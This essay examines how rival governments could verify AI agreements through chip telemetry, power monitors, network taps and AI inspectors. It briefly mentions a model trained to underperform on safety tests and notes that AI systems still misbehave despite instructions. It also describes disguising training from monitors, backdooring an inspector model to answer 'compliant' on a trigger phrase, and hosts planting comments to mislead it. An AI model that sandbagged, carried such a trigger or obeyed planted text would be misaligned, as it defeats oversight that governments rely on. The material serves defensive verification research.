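*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes three levels of reporting. The first is compute accounting, in which meters on the chip would count clock cycles or other signs of activity. A verifier would then not have to guess how efficiently the chips ran, a source of uncertainty that left 65 million chip-hours in doubt in the earlier 90-day example. The second is workload classification, in which the chip's records would indicate what kind of job it was doing. The third is detailed workload verification, which would prove particular facts about the job without revealing its code or data.

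Part of what this requires already exists. Nvidia's chips measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed, and ordinary software can read the figures every second without slowing the chip. But the operator controls that software and could return invented numbers. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, set out three protections that a chip would need before a verifier could trust its figures:

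- the operator must not be able to alter the readings before the reporting program receives them;
- the chip must sign each report with a key built into the hardware, in a way that prevents anyone from sending an old report again;
- the machine must confirm when it starts that the reporting program is the approved one.

Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could offer the most transparency of any layer of verification. They also warn that operators might have to replace existing chips with weak security, and that the verifier may not trust the chip's manufacturer. The second problem is hard to solve by inspection. In 2013, researchers showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a security circuit by changing the trace chemicals in its silicon, without adding parts visible under a microscope.

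### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

The most ambitious built-in design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which David Dalrymple first proposed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, develops the design. Petrie and colleagues want hardware to do the job of a neutral inspector because they doubt that the major powers could find a person or organization they would all trust.

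The design's two main parts are a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read all data and instructions going to and from the chip, and it encrypts and signs what it sends out. The enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tampers with it, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the private key, so the chip can no longer sign reports. Owners could also choose a version that permanently disables the chip by blowing tiny fuses in it. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

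Suppose two governments agree that no training run may exceed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a developer carries out the earlier example run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. Each guarantee processor counts the work of its own chip, about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The processors confirm one another's identity, add up their counts, and sign a single statement that the run stayed below the limit. The other government learns that the run complied, but not the exact total, the size of the model or how it works.

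The same equipment could enforce the limit if its owner set it to refuse jobs above a certain size or to require a license that expires. A guarantee processor might also have to install a software update regularly, for example every three months, or else block the chip. These updates would let governments fix security flaws and revise the rules, including any compute threshold, as AI changes.

Whoever controls the updates has power over every chip that depends on them. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether the owner alone would set the rules or a group of states would have to agree on them. In the strongest version, a large new training run would need approval from several states. That would come close to the jointly controlled off-switches that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want alongside sabotage. A government worried about a rival's project could then withhold its approval instead of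 attacking. But the rival would have to let foreign officials stop its largest data centers, and it is unlikely to give that power to a government that threatens sabotage.

A flexHEG could also test a model during training and halt the run if the score passed a threshold. However, a developer could train the model to underperform on these tests, and Petrie and colleagues describe making the tests reliable in that case as a very difficult open problem.

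Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but early versions may be less secure and able to apply only simple rules. The designs would have to be open to inspection, and all sides would need to monitor the factories. They expected part of the incentive to come from a January 2025 US export framework that set security requirements for some foreign data centers, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework. Companies still have a commercial reason to want some of the technology, since it would also protect their models from theft.

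### A retrofit for governments that trust no common processor

FlexHEGs would require new hardware and a guarantee processor that both governments trust. A low-trust design avoids both requirements by adding equipment to existing data centers and letting each government use its own computers to check the other's.

The design treats a group of servers as a sealed area with only a few network links to the outside. Passive splitters on these links divide the light in the optical fiber and send a copy of the signal to a network tap. A splitter contains no software, so technicians from both countries can examine it. In Cankaya and colleagues' proposal for hashing a site's traffic, the tap sits in a gateway device that also records the time.

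From there, an audit would go through these steps:

1. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the traffic itself.
2. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
3. The operator puts the data into a small, isolated computing room on its own site, and computers there confirm that the data match the hashes.
4. Each side's computers rerun the recorded work and compare their results.
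5. The room releases a short answer in a format that both governments have agreed on.

The operator also has to know that the verifier's equipment isn't leaking secrets. A second splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out. The operator calculates the same hashes and checks that nothing else has left the building. Equipment that passes data in only one direction prevents the verifier from using its questions to extract information.

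This arrangement is likely to suit Washington and Beijing better than a common chip, because neither has to trust the other's processors. Guards or cameras would still have to protect the taps, and engineers would have to rule out other routes for data to leave the servers. Training is harder to monitor than inference, because thousands of chips exchange far more data than a chatbot sends its customers. The sealed area might have to include an entire cluster, and a training run spread over several data centers would need monitored links between them.

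Most of the low-trust design has not been built. Cankaya and colleagues present a schematic of their gateway, and engineers have tested the other parts only separately, if at all.

### Telling training from inference

A simpler monitor would only classify the work as training or inference. Four experiments from 2026 tried this using electrical measurements or the chip's own counters. The results were good on ordinary work but more mixed when the experimenters disguised the training.

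Training draws power in a recognizable pattern. A chip first runs the model forward, as it does in inference, then works backward to calculate how to change the parameters, and finally updates them. Its power draw dips briefly during the update. When thousands of chips train together, they also alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls at that rate.

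Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, taken once a second. Their data came from 1,404 runs on 9 chip models, about 117 chip-hours of training, inference and other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of the measured time windows correctly and mislabeled 3.06 percent of the other work as training. When trained on eight of the chip models, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on ordinary work from the ninth.

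They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier to detect them. Before the classifier had seen examples of the hardest disguises, it detected between 43 and 87 percent of them. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of it. This is encouraging for deterrence because a run that worries a rival would use thousands of chips, though the experiment used no more than eight. All these figures hold only if the operator cannot forge the readings.

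An outside sensor removes the need for that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier was 97 percent accurate on models it had not been trained on. They then added 680 recordings of AI training disguised in four ways. The improved classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises without having been trained on them. It caught 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule to detect the dip in power.

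The probe has to be inside the server, close to the chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* examines a cheaper arrangement, with one meter on the power supply for a whole facility. The method follows the once-a-second rhythm even as it drifts. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Only one of eight disguises worked well, and it was still detected in at least 87 percent of cases when the meter ran for a day. These results come from simulated power traces, and the researchers chose some of the settings for inference themselves. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also cause false alarms.

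Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach, based on the single intrusive visit that Scher and Thiergart had suggested. A monitor learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else, so nobody has to predict how an operator might disguise training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, some only about five seconds long, with a typical delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on every chip at a 100,000-chip site would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so verifiers would have to look for alarms that many chips raised together.

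| Experiment | Sensor and data | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters in 9 chip models, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% caught for the hardest new disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip, 930 ordinary recordings | 97% accuracy on new models | At least 99% caught for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
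| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Meter for a whole site, simulated data | At least 96% of training caught, 1% false alarms | At least 87% caught over a day |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one chip, 23.4 hours | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden periods caught |

Kimpson's method depends on recordings of permitted work. If inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip does it. In a test without recordings of idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. A verifier would soon notice this, but if an operator had tampered with the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising false alarms. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording closely. Testing the monitor on known training would expose some of these failures but not all.

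The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The one that worked against the site-wide meter needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result in small training runs. If this held at scale, hiding the example run would take between 5.2 and 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A state might accept the extra compute for a decisive advantage, but the project would need two to four times as many chip-hours and would be easier to notice in other ways.

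No published experiment appears to have tested a classifier that uses network traffic alone. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could, within a year, develop a way to classify workloads by the communication between chips in a server. They doubted the method would be useful, because training and inference both spread work across the chips in a server.

These classifiers would help a verifier enforce a limit on training, but they would not help it detect an intelligence recursion, which runs largely on inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as their methods converge, and that developers can increasingly improve results by using more compute for inference.

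### How soon the equipment could be ready

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, has published the broadest assessment of readiness. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that governments could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. They rate several kinds of agreement twice, once for today and once assuming five years of serious effort:

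| Example agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

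A threshold on training runs or automated research would fall under the fourth row. Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small data centers, so an agreement that covered only the largest sites might be easier to verify. In one scheme they describe, data centers would install simple, narrow-purpose monitoring devices, and the two sides would build a data center that both had checked, where computers could examine sensitive records without revealing them. This shared data center is a larger version of the audit room in the low-trust design.

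Estimates of how long location checks will take to develop depend on whom the checks must stop. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of about one year is for enforcing export controls, where a check is useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to four years is for checks that must work against states determined to cheat. Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing location software based on signal delay, which should shorten the wait for the basic version.

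Reporting and limits built into chips are further away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the flexHEG framework in April 2026 as still in early design, and even a finished design would go only into new chips. Monitors outside the chips can be added sooner, but Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both kinds of system until research has advanced substantially. They suggest pilot projects and organized attempts to break the systems. Two governments that wanted inspections next year would have to rely mainly on chip counts, staff interviews and intelligence.

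### Washington, Beijing and the chip itself

The United States is moving toward mandatory chip reporting, though its purpose is export control. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to keep advanced American chips sent abroad from ending up in countries such as China. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and that July the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location features in chips. Chipmakers resisted these efforts. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, although several investigations had found such diversion.

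The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Accounts of that version differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a House committee's press release, says the bill required location verification. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill did not force companies to add tracking or remote shutdown and let existing security practices count.

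By November the Senate had put the bill into its annual defense legislation. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers without endorsing it. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the final package, which Congress had not yet passed. The bill would require companies to have a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism, so a company might comply without any signal from the chip.

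Nvidia has since changed its position. An industry group it belongs to had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland writes that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits.

China has treated such features as a threat. In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone else to access or control a chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors.

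The regulator did not publish evidence of one. Its suspicion is still a serious obstacle to verification, because a feature that reports a chip's location to an American company could worry China even if it worked as described. The American government would probably object just as strongly to Chinese reporting equipment in American data centers. Petrie and colleagues demand open designs and monitored factories to meet this objection, but Nvidia's software comes from a single company under American jurisdiction.

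American legislation would also leave out most of what rivals need to know about each other. The Chip Security Act applies to chips sent abroad, so it would give Beijing no information about clusters in the United States. It could help Washington detect chips smuggled into China, but it would not cover chips China makes itself, such as Huawei's Ascend line. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, and another bill in the same package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block more advanced chips for at least 18 months. As American sales shrink, a growing share of China's new compute is likely to come from chips that American reporting requirements cannot cover.

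Outside monitors are easier to apply to both countries' hardware, since a current probe or network tap works without the chipmaker's cooperation. They would still need new testing, because all the measurements in these experiments came from Nvidia chips. Kimpson's method may adapt most easily, because it learns from recordings made on the operator's own hardware.

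## Using AI systems as inspectors

Monitors on chips and cables can show how much a site computes and roughly what kind of work it does, but not what the work is for. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. In a data center, permitted and prohibited computation leave no physical traces that distinguish them. The evidence is in the code, logs and prompts, which a developer has good reason to keep from foreign officials.

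An AI inspector would be a language model that examines material on site, answers a question both governments have approved, and releases only a compliance verdict. The two sides would then wipe the computer it ran on. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that both sides can examine a program down to the byte and build it to retain nothing, and that nobody can give the same assurance about a person.

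Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the idea one paragraph. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) develop it further, though not for rival states, in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*. They argue that a capable model could act as a trusted third party to which two parties who distrust each other could both show their secrets. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' passwords safely. The two agree on a model and a prompt, the model reads the company's code and database, and the system outputs only "YES" or "NO."

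### The steps of an inspection

Suppose two governments agree that no AI system may start a large training run without human approval, and one wants to inspect the other's 100,000-chip site. The inspection would need five steps.

1. **Agree on the model and the question.** Both sides approve one model, the wording of its instructions, the files it may read and the answers it may give. They exchange hashes of the model and instructions so that neither side can substitute others later.
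2. **Run the model on hardware that neither side controls alone.** Otherwise the host could forge the verdict, or the visitors could copy the files. Many commercial chips offer a partial solution called confidential computing, which runs the program in a trusted execution environment. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program by its hash.
3. **Show that the inputs are complete.** The hashes from network taps in the low-trust design would serve here too, since they prevent the host from writing new logs for the occasion.
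4. **Restrict the output.** Equipment outside the model passes on a yes or a no and blocks everything else, so a faulty or malicious model cannot send out a file.
5. **Wipe the memory.** The model's parameters stay fixed during the inspection, so only the computer's working memory holds the host's secrets. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to guarantee this kind of forgetting, and that operators would need costly measures such as cutting the power.

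Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that an attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program protects anyone's data. The software could expose private data by sending it to another server, without breaking the chip's encryption. Both governments would therefore have to read all the software around the model.

Each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so ten well-chosen questions could narrow a secret number, such as the size of a model, to about a thousandth of its possible range. The governments would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers. A computer could also leak information by failing on purpose, so MIRI's low-trust design includes an agreed limit on failures.

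Wiping the computer also destroys the inspector's reasoning. A government that received only the word "violation" could not ask what the inspector had found, and might have to decide whether to resort to sabotage without knowing. But the host would still have the files and both sides the model, so they could rerun the inspection. If the software repeats its results exactly, they would get the same verdict and could trace how the model reached it. MIRI's design also allows a finding of non-compliance to point to the hashes of the suspicious data, so investigators would know where to look.

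### Cryptography, people and models compared

Cryptographers already have ways to reveal an answer without revealing the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own input secret. These methods rest on mathematical assumptions, and in some cases on the assumption that the parties do not collude, so nobody has to trust a model's judgment.

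Cryptographic methods require someone to turn the question into an exact calculation. That is possible for "Did this run use less than 3 × 10^26 FLOP?" but not for "Does this code belong to a project in which AI designs its successor?" Answering the second question cryptographically requires running a language model inside the cryptography, which is very slow. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes to produce one token, the word fragment in which language models write. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about three and a half days. They also cite tests in which confidential computing slowed models by less than 7 percent.

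Human inspectors can work under managed access, in which the host covers what they don't need to see, as with the warheads under START. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI companies, which would show some information only on their own premises, to part of the audit team, under a nondisclosure agreement. The risk of being sued can make a professional auditor keep such an agreement, but it would do little to restrain an inspector who reports to a rival's intelligence service.

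| Method | Cost | What it can check | What it leaks | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic methods | Low for simple calculations, minutes per token for a language model | Exact statements | Nothing beyond the answer, if the mathematics holds | Mathematical assumptions and correct software |
| Human inspectors under managed access | Salaries, travel and escorts | Almost anything, including what staff say | Whatever inspectors see and remember | The inspectors' discretion |
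| AI inspector | Close to that of ordinary inference | Code, logs and text | The verdict, plus any hidden channel | The model, the hardware and the wiping |

Shumailov and colleagues accept that their approach offers weaker guarantees than cryptography. Human language is imprecise, so for many questions nobody can define the correct answer mathematically, let alone prove that the model will give it. They suggest combining the two methods, using a model for the unstructured part of a task and cryptography for the exact part.

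### What engineers have tried

The closest thing to a diplomatic trial is a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. According to Harack, the participants inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organization, so neither side had to show its data to the other. He argues that institutes and companies could use this approach at scale today. He does not mention an AI model judging whether anyone had broken a rule, so the demonstration is evidence that data can stay private during an inspection more than evidence that an AI can act as the inspector. The participants also wanted the demonstration to succeed, unlike a state hiding a project.

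Companies already sell services built on the same principle. Gloria Z describes systems from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil that let a user's device check an attestation before sending anything to an AI model. These systems give engineers practice and a commercial reason to fix faults. However, they mainly protect customers from the company running the service, whereas an AI inspector would have to withstand a state trying to break into hardware in that state's own building.

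Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working version of Shumailov and colleagues' proposal. They ran language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential-computing mode and gave them three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding what several private collections had in common, and searching a private database. They then wrote questions designed to make the models reveal names, places and other protected details.

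Without extra defenses, hostile questions extracted protected details from some models every time, so a sealed computer does not keep secrets if the model inside will repeat them. Duddu and He trained the models to resist and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote any that leaked, which cut average leakage to 5 percent or less. The signed attestations added less than 0.2 percent to the running time, but the checking model made answers take roughly four to six times as long.

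The experiment provides limited evidence about inspections for two reasons. First, the protected details were ones that a standard program could recognize, such as names, dates and phone numbers, so the test doesn't show how well the defenses would protect a training method. Second, it tested whether hostile questions could extract secrets, but not whether a hostile document could trick the model into a wrong answer. Restricting the model to a yes or no would largely avoid the first problem, because a single word cannot reveal a training method, but it would not help with the second.

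In the database task, the models took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds per record. At that speed, 22 to 37 of the example site's 100,000 chips could read a million records a day. MIRI wants verification to cost less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. A larger model reading longer records would need many more chips but could still fit within that limit. If trusted chips were scarce, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using them only to test finished models in a way that other countries can verify.

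Accuracy is less encouraging. On the document task, Duddu and He's protected models scored 0.62 to 0.80 out of 1 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, about as well as the same models without protection. In a small test by Shumailov and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash checked whether 1,000 random networks were colored so that no two connected points shared a color. It was right 35 percent of the time and approved only 14 percent of the correct colorings. An inspector with that record would clear about one honest site in seven. The model is old, and the task suits ordinary software better. The researchers noticed that the model wrote a correct program for the task more often than it did the task correctly itself, which suggests that an AI inspector should write and run code for anything it can calculate.

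Audits of willing companies do not yet meet the standard that rivals would need. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two not yet feasible, technically or organizationally, and recommend pilots. One technique they propose is using AI to analyze information that is too sensitive for a company to share directly.

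No test of an AI inspector between rival states is publicly known. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that the field is tiny and underfunded, and that the AI treaty verification community is "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China. An inspector that both China and a rival state could trust would need Chinese engineers to help build it and try to break it.

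Experience with nuclear arms control suggests that AI inspectors could take a long time to develop. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes methods that can confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design, though they often need specialized equipment and give only a one-time measurement. An international partnership has spent more than a decade developing inspection tools and has tried them in notional exercises. Those tools check whether an object is a warhead, which is simpler than checking whether a laboratory has automated its research.

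### Staged evidence

An AI inspector can judge only the files it receives. The hashes do not stop the host from writing misleading records from the start. The host might label an AI system's research prompts as customer requests, or have a person approve hundreds of training runs without looking at them. It could also address the inspector directly, for example by writing in a code comment that officials have already cleared that section.

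If the agreed model is public, the host can search in private for inputs that fool it, a risk Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but then the host could not check what it was letting into its data center. The same conflict arises over test questions. Harack notes that the inspecting side may have to hide them, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons itself contains such knowledge and because a host that knows the questions can prepare for them.

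MIRI proposes letting inspectors re-examine old evidence with new software. The host would have to keep its records or be able to reproduce them, and could not know which model would read them two years later. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret must also succeed every time. If a disguise fooled the inspector on 95 percent of records and the errors were independent, it would have about a 0.6 percent chance of working on all of 100 sampled records. But a disguise that fools a model once will probably fool it again on similar records, so checking with a different model would help more than checking additional records with the same one.

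The host might also present the wrong model for testing. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research suggests requiring proof that the tested model has the same code and parameters as the one being trained or used. This works only for models on monitored machines. A reply under *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the forum version of MIRI's design, treats undeclared data centers as more of a political problem than a technical one.

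### An inspector that one side trained

Whoever trains the inspector could give it a backdoor, so that it answers "compliant" whenever a certain phrase appears in the files. An attestation would not reveal this, because it identifies the parameters that ran, and nobody can yet read a large model's parameters well enough to rule out every hidden behavior. Shumailov and colleagues deal with the problem by assuming that someone has already checked the model for known vulnerabilities and backdoors, and that monitoring tools can stop it if something goes wrong.

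Two governments could train an AI inspector together and use exact replay, as in the Open-1B project, to confirm that the agreed data and code produced the agreed parameters. This would expose secret training steps but not a trigger hidden in the data, so both sides would also have to search the data. Even an inspector that nobody has corrupted may be unreliable, since AI systems in 2026 can still badly misbehave despite their instructions.

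Hardware raises a similar difficulty. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and they leave out attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. He instead suggests the jointly checked data center that he and colleagues described in an earlier report. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem. According to MIRI, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

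Proponents therefore suggest that each side run its own verifier. The audit room in MIRI's design already holds a computer from each country. Each country could load a model it had trained itself, but both models would have to answer the same question. The room releases a verdict only if the two computers' results match.

| Visitor's verifier | Host's verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Compliant | The room releases a clean verdict |
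| Violation | Violation | The room releases the finding |
| Violation | Compliant | No verdict, and an investigation follows |
| Compliant | Violation | No verdict, and an investigation follows |

This arrangement limits what a corrupt verifier can do, because neither the visitor's machine nor the host's can decide alone whether a site is compliant. But a cheating host can program its verifier to answer "compliant," so a real violation would probably end in disagreement. Two honest models might also disagree about an ambiguous file. MIRI's design does not define the investigation that follows a disagreement, because the question is partly political. MIRI recommends that the two sides agree in advance on how to disclose more information, step by step, until they can attribute the problem to a fault or to cheating. The hardest cases would return to human investigators, and the host would have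 to show them some of what the AI inspector was meant to keep private.

### Questions that a yes or no cannot settle

If the two governments had not agreed on what "destabilizing" means, a model's yes-or-no answer would depend on its training. A model made in California and one made in Beijing might give opposite answers about the same logs, even if neither contained a backdoor.

A narrower question would reduce this problem. For the agreement in the earlier example, the governments could ask whether any training run above 10^24 FLOP began in a given month without a named person's approval. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI systems used to develop algorithms should keep logs of their activities and observations for a trusted verifier, and those logs would contain much of the information needed. But ordinary software could do most of this check by comparing a list of runs with a list of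 approvals. A narrow question is also easier to evade, for example by splitting a run into smaller ones.

An AI inspector is most useful for questions between these extremes, such as whether the people who approved the runs had any real influence over them. To answer that, it would have to read messages, compare what the AI systems proposed with what people changed, and check how long each approval took. The governments could allow a third answer, "unclear," so that the model does not have to report either a violation or compliance when it is unsure. A host might then try to make its records confusing enough to get that answer every time, so repeated unclear results would need consequences too.

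The two governments could test their question before using it. Each would write sample cases about invented laboratories, and they would compare the inspector's answers with their own. If they could not agree on the right answer to a case, they would discover that they disagreed about the red line itself before any real project depended on it.

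## Whether better evidence reduces false alarms

Even a reliable inspector, human or AI, can't make a suspicious government certain whether a rival has crossed a threshold, so the government still has to decide whether to attack based on a probability. Better evidence prevents a mistaken attack only if it shifts that probability enough to change the decision. The shift needed depends on what the government fears and what it would lose by attacking.

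### An alarm and an inspection in numbers

Suppose a government believes that 5 percent of the foreign AI projects it watches are forbidden, meaning they cross a threshold both sides accept. It uses an indicator, such as a jump in a site's power use, that fires for 90 percent of forbidden projects and 20 percent of ordinary ones. When the indicator fires, inspectors visit. They flag 90 percent of the forbidden projects they visit and 2 percent of the ordinary ones. These rates are illustrative. The monitors in the 2026 experiments did better on ordinary work and sometimes worse on disguised training.

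| Out of 1,000 projects | Forbidden | Ordinary | Share that are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Indicator stays silent | 5 | 760 | 0.7% |
| Indicator fires | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Indicator fires, inspectors flag the site | 40.5 | 3.8 | 91% |
| Indicator fires, inspectors report it clean | 4.5 | 186.2 | 2.4% |

This indicator catches 90 percent of forbidden projects, but about four in five of its alarms are false. It also flags a fifth of ordinary projects, which outnumber forbidden ones by 19 to 1 and so set off far more alarms.

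Multiplying odds gives the same result. The government starts with odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence from a forbidden project divided by the chance of seeing it from an ordinary one. The alarm has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5, which raises the odds to 0.237, or 19 percent. A flag from the inspectors has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45 and raises the odds from 0.237 to 10.7, or 91 percent. A clean report has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.98 = 0.102 and lowers the odds from 0.237 to 0.024, or 2.4 percent.

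Inspectors who want to reassure a rival should therefore focus mainly on reducing missed detections. If they halved their false flag rate to 1 percent, the probability that a flag is correct would rise from 91 to 96 percent, but the probability that a clean report is wrong would still be about 2.4 percent. Raising their detection rate from 90 to 99 percent would reduce that probability to 0.2 percent.

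### How much doubt is enough to attack

A simple rule connects the probability to the decision. Let p be the probability that the project is forbidden, L the loss the government expects if such a project succeeds, C the cost of attacking, including retaliation, and s the chance that an attack stops the project. If the government holds back, its expected loss is p × L. If it attacks, it pays C and on average still loses (1 − s) × p × L. Attacking looks better when

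p > C ÷ (s × L)

The right-hand side is the bar that the evidence has to clear.

| L compared with C | Chance that an attack works | Bar | After an alarm (19%) | After an alarm and a clean report (2.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 100% | 20% | Hold back | Hold back |
| 10 times | 100% | 10% | Attack | Hold back |
| 50 times | 50% | 4% | Attack | Hold back |
| 50 times | 100% | 2% | Attack | Attack |

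The case for inspections is strongest in the second row. Without them, the government would attack all 235 projects that set off the indicator, and 190 of those would be ordinary. With them, it would attack about 44, and about 4 of those would be ordinary. But it would also spare four or five forbidden projects that it would have attacked without inspections.

In the last row, the clean report does not change the government's decision. Its threshold of 2 percent is lower than the 5 percent probability it assumed before it had any evidence, so only a silent indicator or a better inspection would reassure it. Slightly better inspectors might be enough, since a detection rate of 92 percent would lower the probability after a clean report to 1.9 percent. But a government this frightened might also doubt that its inspectors are as good as they claim.

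L is a belief about the future, so people who expect different things from AI will estimate it very differently. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make a preventive war more or less likely. A later RAND version of the study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, found that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. According to the study's summary, reprinted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about these outcomes may increase the pressure to strike, or it may discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

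The bar also differs by type of attack. Suppose a missile strike has a bar of 10 percent. A covert cyberattack that costs a tenth as much and works half the time would then have a bar of 2 percent. After a clean report, the government in the example would not launch missiles but would still sabotage the project. The better cyberattacks that the MAIM proposal calls for would therefore make each mistaken attack less destructive, but they would probably also lead to more mistaken attacks by lowering the bar.

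### Linked errors, refusals and late reports

The figures of 91 and 2.4 percent hold only if the inspectors' mistakes are independent of the indicator's, and they may not be. For example, a company that uses thousands of AI agents to run experiments for drug makers might set off a power alarm, and an inspector might then mistake it for a laboratory automating its own research.

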